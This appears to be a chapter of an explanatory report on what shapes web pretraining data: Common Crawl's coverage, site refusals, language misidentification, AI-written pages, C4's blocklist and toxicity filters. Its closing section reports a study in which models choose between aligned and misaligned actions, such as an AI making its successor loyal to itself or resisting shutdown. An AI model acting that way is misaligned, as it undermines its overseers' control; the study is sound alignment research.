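Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested whether a site's position in the web's network of links affects what a model learns. They scored sites by how often each lies on the shortest path between two others, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 28 billion tokens each. Compared with models trained on a uniform sample, those trained on text from the most central sites scored 1.4 points higher on symbolic and algorithmic reasoning, while those trained on text from the least central sites did better on factual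 and commonsense questions. An even mixture of the two gave an average of 41.4% over 23 tasks, against 39.8% for the uniform sample. The gains and the models are small, but the results count against the idea that little-linked pages add little to training. However, other filters had already cleaned this text, all of it came from sites that Common Crawl had chosen to visit, and nobody can run the same test on the sites it passed over.

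Some pages are incomplete because the crawler stops downloading a file at a fixed size. It does this partly because some addresses, such as internet radio streams, send data endlessly. Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees* gives the limit as 1 MiB before March 2025 and 5 MiB since. One MiB is about a million characters, so few ordinary pages reached the old limit, though a long illustrated report easily could.

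Common Crawl's crawler cannot collect pages behind a login, and it also misses some public pages. If people share a link to a new site only on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, the crawler will not find the site.

### The domains in every crawl

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) used 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 to estimate how steadily the crawler returns to the same domains. All three work at Common Crawl. Their method comes from ecology, where a biologist estimates the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. The set of domains on the web also changes between crawls, so a domain missing from the second crawl may have disappeared, or the crawler may have skipped it.

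Two numbers separate these possibilities. Coverage, *c*, is the fraction of reachable domains that one crawl catches, and retention, *α*, is the fraction of them that survives until the next crawl. A domain in one crawl then turns up again *k* crawls later with probability

$$g(k) = c\,\alpha^{k}$$

Suppose 72% of a crawl's domains reappear in the next crawl and 64.8% in the one after that. Retention is then 0.648 / 0.72 = 0.9, and coverage is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8.

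The same two numbers should also predict how many different domains a series of crawls collects in total. Paris and colleagues made both calculations, and the results did not match. The simple model treats all domains alike, but some appear in every crawl. So they added a core, a fraction *κ* of reachable domains that never disappear and that every crawl collects. Both calculations then gave a *κ* of about 0.4.

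Because the crawler catches all of the core and only part of the rest, the core's share of a crawl, *μ*, is larger than its share of the reachable web:

$$\mu = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c}$$

Paris and colleagues report a coverage of about 0.78. If that is the coverage outside the core, *μ* is 46%. One of their formulas uses *κ* where their definitions seem to call for *μ*, so the 40% may already be the core's share of a crawl. Either way, the model implies that between two fifths and half of the domains in each crawl appear in every crawl. These domains probably make up an even larger share of the pages, since high-ranking domains also have bigger page allowances.

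The coverage estimate of 0.78 is a share of what the crawler's settings allow it to reach, and repeated crawls cannot be used to count domains beyond that. A surviving domain that is reachable but outside the core would have a 22% chance of being missed by one crawl and about a 1% chance of being missed by three in a row, and dataset builders usually combine many crawls. So when a domain is absent for years, a low rank, a login requirement or a refusal to be crawled is a likelier explanation than chance. However, the model is too simple here. Its two calculations of coverage outside the core still disagree somewhat, which Paris and colleagues take as a sign that the crawler catches some of these domains much less often than others.

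### Languages

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that English is the main language of 50.5% of the million most visited websites, followed by Japanese (6.2%) and Spanish (6.0%). Their list is based on usage of Google's Chrome browser, which is low in mainland China, so it undercounts Chinese-language websites. A billion-token sample they took from a September 2025 crawl had roughly the same mix of languages and topics, but with more German and less pornography.

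The crawl represents the popular web fairly well but the world's population poorly, since only about one person in five speaks English. Part of the skew towards English arises because Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, so a site that offers several languages may send them the English version. The crawl engineer told Baack that, with more time or money, the first priority would be wider language and regional coverage. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, lists overlooked languages as a growing part of the organisation's work.

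After a crawler collects pages in a small language, a program must still identify the language, and even a fairly accurate program can produce a corpus that is mostly in other languages. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in Scots, and the program recognises 95% of Scots pages and mislabels one in 1,000 other pages as Scots. Out of 100 million pages, it will correctly label 950 as Scots and mislabel about 100,000, so less than 1% of the resulting "Scots" corpus is in Scots. The same rate of false matches would barely affect an English corpus of 50 million pages. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but also lose some of the 950 Scots pages.

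*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) showed how common such errors were. Reviewers read samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets, and at least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. *CommonLID* (2026), a newer test on web pages whose makers include Common Crawl staff, found that earlier tests had overstated the accuracy of language identifiers for many languages. For these languages, the number of tokens in a dataset is a poor guide to how much of the language a model can learn from it. The errors involve both selection bias and label bias, since some text in a language is left out and other text is wrongly labelled as that language.

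### Which websites refuse

A website can refuse particular crawlers by name in its robots.txt file. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect such requests, and refusals rose from then on. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites. They also looked at 3,668 news outlets rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check.

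| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| Shopping sites in the top million | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |

A similar share of the top million sites, 9.5%, blocked CCBot. Only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler, so most of the sites that blocked CCBot were not blocking all crawlers. Among the rated outlets, 58.0% of the politically neutral ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

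The last three rows of the table matter most for the sample. Suppose half the news text in a corpus comes from highly factual outlets and half from outlets rated low for factuality. If refusals remove text in proportion to the outlets that refuse, the highly factual outlets keep 44.6% of their text and the low-rated outlets keep 96.3%. The highly factual share of the corpus's news text then falls from 50% to 32%, whatever the size of the crawl.

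*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found the same gap with a different list of sites and a broader definition of refusal. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites disallowed at least one of 63 AI crawlers. Misinformation sites often have no such file, and among all working sites the shares are 58% and 7%. The share of reputable sites refusing had been 23% in September 2023. Both studies use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the second confirms how the rated sites behave but does not test whether the ratings are right. Popularity may explain some of the gap, since bigger sites block more and reputable outlets tend to be bigger.

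More recent counts are harder to compare. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), from a little-known publisher, examined the 10,000 most popular sites in November 2026 and found that 17.8% of those with a readable robots.txt file blocked CCBot. The figure first published was 26.1%, because AnswerIndex had counted sites that refused requests for the file as blocking every crawler. Under the web standard, crawlers should treat such sites as having set no restrictions.

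Websites can also refuse collection in their terms of service. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 websites in *Consent in Crisis*. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that, in this audit, robots.txt files restricted about 5% of C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl, but the share rose to 45% when terms of service were included. Crawlers cannot easily read these terms because they are written in ordinary prose. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and *Time* now block every AI crawler they have not approved. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, expects a standard robots.txt opt-out for AI training in early 2027.

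### What changed in the datasets

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effects of websites refusing collection in FineWeb, an English dataset that the company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. They compared its text from a 2020 crawl with its text from a 2025 crawl, each more than 170 billion tokens. The share from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. These appear to be shares of all the text, since 0.46% of 170 billion tokens is about 800 million, a plausible amount for a few thousand news sites.

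The same passage reports that hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. These can hardly be shares of all the text, because nearly half of a general web corpus would then be hyperpartisan. They may be shares of the text from politically rated sites, but the paper does not give the denominator. The paper later reports that hyperpartisan text of both kinds combined rose from 27.7% to 31.0% of tokens over the same years, a relative increase of 12%. Its discussion section gives increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right between the periods before and after 2023. It is hard to see how all of these figures could describe the same trend, and it would be unwise to rely on any of them for its size.

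The word "hyperpartisan" is also a problem, because the sites it covers seem to include those of universities and churches as well as political propaganda. For the later figures, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classed a site by which party's registered voters had shared its links on Twitter. The word pairs that distinguish the left-wing group from balanced sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, and those for the right-wing group include "Jesus" with "God".

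The fall in factual news is the clearest of these results, but it rests on a comparison of two dates, and refusals are only one of the things that changed between them. The fall is consistent with the blocking figures and with a comparison of sites by audience. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with one-sided audiences blocked CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites blocked GPTBot, against about 7% of the one-sided ones, and the pattern for CCBot was similar.

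Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, however, found that the share of text that Hugging Face's scoring model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. They had sampled 10,000 snippets from every FineWeb release since 2015, expecting that refusals might lower the text's educational quality. The share rose even though many good sources had left. In their sample of text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, over 20% came from domains that by August 2025 were blocking CCBot from those very pages. One possible explanation is that the web produces plenty of replacement text that the scoring model rates highly. The score does not measure whether that text is as accurate as what it replaced.

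### Models trained without the refusing sites

When sites refuse crawlers, the effect on a trained model may differ from the effect on the dataset. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect on models by training otherwise identical ones with and without the refusing sites. They started from FineWeb-Edu and removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, excluded at least one crawler on their list. Common Crawl follows the robots.txt in force at the time of each visit, so its older crawls still hold pages from many sites that have since refused. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. The shares of news and of science and technology fell a little, and the share of personal blogs rose.

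Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.5% on ten general tests when their training data included the sites that refuse collection and 42.8% when it didn't. The second model's advantage comes entirely from one test of pronoun resolution, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine, its average was 0.3 points lower. Both differences in the average are small. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers entirely, about another 4% of the text, and the average barely changed.

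They attribute this partly to other sites copying newspaper articles or reporting the same facts. The proportion of documents that share a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% when the refusing sites were excluded. Some of a publisher's text can therefore remain in the sample after its site is withdrawn.

The model trained without the refusing sites did worse in some areas. It was weaker on facts that come from tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to fool a model. On questions about particular *New York Times* articles, it scored 27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with those sites. The loss was most consistent in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens, either with or without the refusing medical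 sites. Including the medical sites raised its score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding the refusing news sites or the refusing mathematics and science sites produced no such gain. The medical sites also made no clear difference when the model had trained on only 100 billion tokens in total.

These results make it hard to argue that a general model needs the refusing sites to be competent. They are weaker evidence about rare facts, which larger models remember better, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size. General tests also cannot detect political slant or a tendency to repeat unreliable claims, which are the problems one would fear from a corpus that has lost its most factual news. Researchers at the same Swiss universities later trained Apertus (2025), a family of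 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, after removing refusing sites from the data in the same retroactive way. Apertus shows that the policy is workable at a much larger scale, but no matching model was trained with the excluded pages, so how much the policy weakened the models is unknown.

### The publishers' case and the dispute over removal

Publishers refuse collection for commercial reasons unrelated to sampling. Reporting is expensive, and they fear that a company that trains on it without paying will offer readers a substitute. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the American trade body News/Media Alliance accuses the archive of abandoning its purpose as a research resource "to enrich large AI companies".

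Common Crawl's director told Baack that if a person may read a page, a machine should be able to as well, and that developers should deal with unwanted content when they use the data. This position protects researchers who study the web. But it means a publisher can refuse commercial training only by leaving the archive, which also removes its pages from research.

Some publishers have been willing to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, a difference the researchers attribute to licensing agreements. The gap in the sample is therefore widest for those who cannot pay, the people Elbaz built the archive for.

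Publishers have no duty to keep other people's datasets balanced, but dataset builders can reduce the skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often a dataset draws on each kind of site to allow for refusals. If 55.4% of highly factual outlets have refused collection, using the remaining ones 2.2 times as often would restore the group's share of the dataset. It would not restore the lost content unless the remaining outlets cover the same subjects. For example, a local paper that never set up a robots.txt file would replace little of a foreign bureau's reporting.

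Common Crawl and its critics also disagree about whether refusing collection has worked. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive contained millions of paywalled articles, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes his charge that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers" and is masking what its archives contain. Rich Skrenta, the foundation's executive director, called the accusation of lying untrue. In the same reply, quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the foundation said that no donor controls what it collects or removes.

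Common Crawl's claim that it never goes behind a paywall and publishers' claim that their paid articles are in its archive may both be true. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from people who have not paid. A crawler that does not run the script receives the full text without logging in.

Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, had opted out and were asking Common Crawl to remove content from dozens of their sites. In June, Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) described a cease-and-desist letter from Digital Content Next, another American trade body. According to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*, the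 trade body's lawyers doubted that the foundation had honoured opt-outs and deleted older pages on request. Even complete deletion would not remove the copies that dataset builders have already downloaded, so refusal works best for new pages. A model's training data may therefore include 2019 coverage from newspapers that have since refused collection, while its coverage of 2026 comes more from sites that still allow it.

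### Pages written by AI

A growing share of those new pages comes from AI models. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing. Most pages in a crawl are old, however, and among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%.

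In the samples from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

The 35% is less certain than the 10%, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date that the researchers could read, and those pages are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be false alarms. When Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through a second detector from the same company, the two agreed on 96% of them, partly because most pages are easy to recognise as human-written. After allowing for chance agreement, the figure is 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the two detectors flag about the same number of pages, this means that both flag only about half the pages that either one flags. Both detectors show a similar overall trend, so the rise is not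 in much doubt.

The figures describe Common Crawl, not the whole web, and Pew notes that sites with paywalls or logins are probably under-represented. The share of AI-written pages therefore depends partly on which publishers refuse collection. If 10 of every 100 pages are AI-written and publishers withdraw 20 of the other 90, the AI-written share rises to 12.5% even though no one has generated a new page. To lower it again, a dataset builder has to filter pages with a detector, and even two detectors from the same company disagree about many of the pages in question.

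## C4 and later harm filters: what is lost when text is removed as offensive or dangerous

Dataset builders discard most of what a crawler collects. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) shows most clearly what a filter for offensive text removes, because outside researchers have rebuilt it with and without that filter. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* how they made C4 from the pages Common Crawl collected in April 2019.

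They kept pages that a language identifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. Within a page, they kept lines of at least three words that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in programming languages and rare in prose. They kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. They also dropped every page containing any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

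C4's creators said they filtered the text to make it more useful. Much of the raw text was menus, error messages and gibberish, and they thought a lot of the other text, including offensive language and source code, was unlikely to help with their test tasks, such as translation and answering questions. Writing code has since become one of the main uses of language models, so their judgement about what was useful depended heavily on the tasks of 2019.

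Google borrowed the blocklist it used for C4. According to notes quoted in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), the stock-photo company Shutterstock used this list of about 400 words to filter its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, and chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A needless entry does almost no harm in autocomplete, because people can still type the word in full. In C4, the same entry deletes whole pages. The balance between the two kinds of error (the inductive risk discussed earlier) may have been right for search suggestions, but Google applied it to a task where wrongly blocking a word does much more harm.

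Builders still use word lists. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose training data was filtered with a list that includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. The paper acknowledges the ambiguity but argues that the strict list is justified because the model was continuing its training on high-quality text, not starting from scratch.

### What the blocklist removed

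Google released the scripts for making C4 but not the dataset, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues produced and publicly released three versions of the dataset in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The last row and last column of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,300 |
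| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The blocklist removed less than 8% of the documents that had passed the other rules, but 21% of the tokens. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, as expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. If a listed word appears once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing one and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. A long court judgment is therefore much more likely to be removed than a product description, even if its language is proper.

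The listed words disappeared from the corpus altogether. Google built the English vocabulary of its T5 model from C4, and Dodge and colleagues note that the model may therefore split "sex" into two pieces, "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, religion, law, politics, gaming and the care of infants. The blocklist therefore removed a great deal besides pornography, though these other removals were not necessarily mistakes, since some of the clusters were hate speech and a page about gaming can be full of abuse.

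They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, such as "Muslim" or "gay", and scored each by how closely it went with removal:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{mention})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A score of zero means that pages mentioning an identity were removed at the average rate. Sexual orientations scored highest, well above racial and ethnic identities. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including discussions of same-sex marriage. Most of these removals therefore did what the list's users wanted, though with so few documents either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

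### Removal by dialect

Nobody knows who wrote most web pages, so Dodge and colleagues looked at dialect instead. They used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets tagged with locations. The model uses the tweets and US census figures on race and ethnicity to identify words typical of places where many Black, Hispanic or white people live. It gives each new text a probability for each of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the most probable one.

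| Most probable variety | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count for African American English with the same model in *Data Caricatures*. They found 447,032 such documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. That is reasonably close to the earlier figure of 42%, but both counts could share the same error because they depend on the same model.

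Deas and colleagues also tested the model. Three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the documents it had selected. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. With a reliable classifier, the share would rise with the probability. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, whose names were common in the tweets.

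The 42% is therefore a removal rate for a mixed set of documents, perhaps half or more of which are not in the dialect. The true rate for the dialect is lower if the blocklist removes spam pages full of search terms more often than real dialect, but it could also be higher. Deas and colleagues also ran a second program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he running" for "he is running", and found that the blocklist made all of them rarer. This gives some support for the direction of the effect, but they ran the program only on documents that the first model had given at least a 30% chance of being in the dialect.

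The blocklist explains only a small part of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up about 0.07% of the documents, and restoring every blocked page would raise that to 0.11%. Most of the shortage arises earlier, from what people post on the open web and what the crawler fetches. C4's other rules may also contribute, especially its 99% threshold for classifying a page as English.

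Not all of the restored pages would be desirable training text, either. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 documents that did show features of African American English were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". At least 12% of the documents the model had labelled as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot. Deas and colleagues argue that a dataset can caricature a community as well as omit it, so switching off the filter would be an incomplete remedy.

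Newer filters seem to have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on web documents labelled as African American or white-aligned English, and 13 gave the African American documents lower scores. They used only documents to which the dialect model gave at least 80% probability, the range in which their annotators had found the fewest genuine examples of the dialect in C4. The result is good evidence of how filters treat text resembling those tweets, but weaker evidence of how they treat the dialect itself.

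### An audit of four filters in 2026

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl archive that mention people's gender or region of origin. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase (a list of slurs) and the Shutterstock list that Google used for C4. The other two are classifiers, one used to build the open dataset Dolma and the other HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

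| Filter | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of transgender people more often. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list and the two classifiers showed no such pattern, so the problem may come more from treating sexual vocabulary as a sign of harm than from harm filtering in general.

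These percentages are based on sentences that, according to Stranisci and colleagues, at least one filter had flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary web text. In C4, the same word list removed less than 8% of whole documents. Selecting only flagged sentences can create a gap between two groups even when the list treats them alike. Suppose the list flags 100 out of 10,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 106 about cisgender people and another 30 about transgender people. The list then accounts for 49% of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 77% of those about transgender people.

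The published rates also don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The list may well remove more text about transgender people, as the 2021 findings on "lesbian" and "gay" suggest, but this audit cannot show how much more.

The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning people from Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and the slur list 0.2%. The Shutterstock rate seems more likely to come from a few phrases repeated many times than from a general pattern in how people write about Central Americans. For example, one escort advertisement copied across hundreds of pages could produce it. The paper's appendix breaks the rates down by region but not by term or website, so the cause is unknown and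 the figure is not a reliable measure of bias against the region.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how people scrape a wart to examine it, which an annotator wanted to keep as health information. The figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues over-sampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than average. The students also saw single sentences, whereas a real filter judges whole documents, and a harmless sentence can come from a vile page.

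The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, mostly because both kept most of them. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. If they removed sentences at similar rates, each removed about one in six, and both removed fewer than two in five of the sentences that at least one of them removed. Labels from two people who disagree this much can show that the filters' decisions are open to dispute, but can't establish which decisions would be right.

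The filters also let through text that other systems would stop. Three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, marked as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences that no filter had flagged. One sentence that passed all four filters advertised cannabis sweets. Dodge and colleagues had already recommended against blocklists, partly because people can be hateful or lewd without using a listed word.

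### The case for removal, and what it costs

A model that has learned abusive text will sometimes produce it, which may rule it out for use in a school or a customer helpline. Developers can later train the model to avoid such text, but research cited by Li and colleagues, whose own experiment appears below, suggests that this training mostly bypasses the mechanism that produces it. Further training can then bring the behaviour back, even by accident. Removing abusive text before training seems safer, and if the removed pages are mostly pornography and abuse, losing some good ones among them might be acceptable.

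In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the same data. One dataset was C4 without its blocklist. They scored each document with Perspective, a Google classifier that rates how likely text is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed the documents above a threshold. They then tested each model on questions from many fields.

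| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering, % |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7 |

Heavier filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, which matters if a model will be used to moderate a forum. Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the user's purpose. A threshold of 0.3 would remove 39% of the documents in C4, while 0.9 would remove 5%.

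Longpre and colleagues concede that the losses in question answering may come simply from having less data. The bottom row of the table is evidence against that being the full explanation, because the model improved after 8% of its training documents were removed. Another possible reason is that toxic documents in C4 were two and a half times as long as the average and, by automated measures, better written. In the other dataset they studied, books had the most profanity and some of the highest quality scores, so a filter that removes profanity also removes some novels. Still, most of the differences in performance are small for experiments of this kind, and the models are tiny by current standards.

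In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether removing such text achieves its purpose once later training is taken into account. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

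| Method of reducing toxicity | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks toxicity, then pushing the activity the other way as the model writes. Li and colleagues attribute the result to how distinctly the model represents toxicity. In a model trained on little toxic text, the representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so pushing against it disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text more accurately when the training data had included 4chan. The benefit peaked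 when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, then declined.

The lowest score required strong steering, which made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little such harm. A company that runs its own chatbot can steer every answer, but someone who downloads an open model can leave the steering out, and will then have the more toxic of the two models. The argument for keeping toxic text is therefore weaker for models that anyone may download.

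Removing dangerous facts is much better justified than removing rude words, even if a builder uses the same software for both. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This is probably because a laboratory procedure depends on facts a model cannot work out from the rest of the web, whereas it can assemble an insult from ordinary words.

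Such a filter can remove individual tokens instead of whole pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that developers might want a model to lack. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest models performed as poorly on medical text as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power.

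They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. This helps a builder who has chosen the right target, but it also means that a bigger model will not make up for choosing the wrong one. A careless filter for dangerous biology could remove advice on treating infections, and C4's blocklist did remove some medical pages. Filtering individual tokens reduces this loss, but builders must still decide which medical facts are too dangerous for a model to learn.

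### Changing what models read about AI

Developers can also select text to influence how a model behaves. The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each.

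One version of the model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter cut 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training, and Tice and colleagues replaced them by repeating documents that had passed, so that the model would not be trained on less text. The other two versions were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

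They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or overseers intended. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the scenarios from published articles and textbooks on AI safety.

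| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The selection of topics therefore affected what the models chose as well as what they knew. Adding examples of good conduct worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement was almost as large on the textbook questions, for which Tice and colleagues wrote no synthetic documents, as on the article questions. This suggests that the model had not simply learned the answers. It could have done so for the article questions, because the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each type for every question.

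The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. A model that guessed at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The bad examples also had no effect on the textbook questions. The improvement from filtering is clearer, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, hostile or not, so we can't tell whether removing only the negative stories would have produced the same gain.

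Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad examples can make later correction easier.

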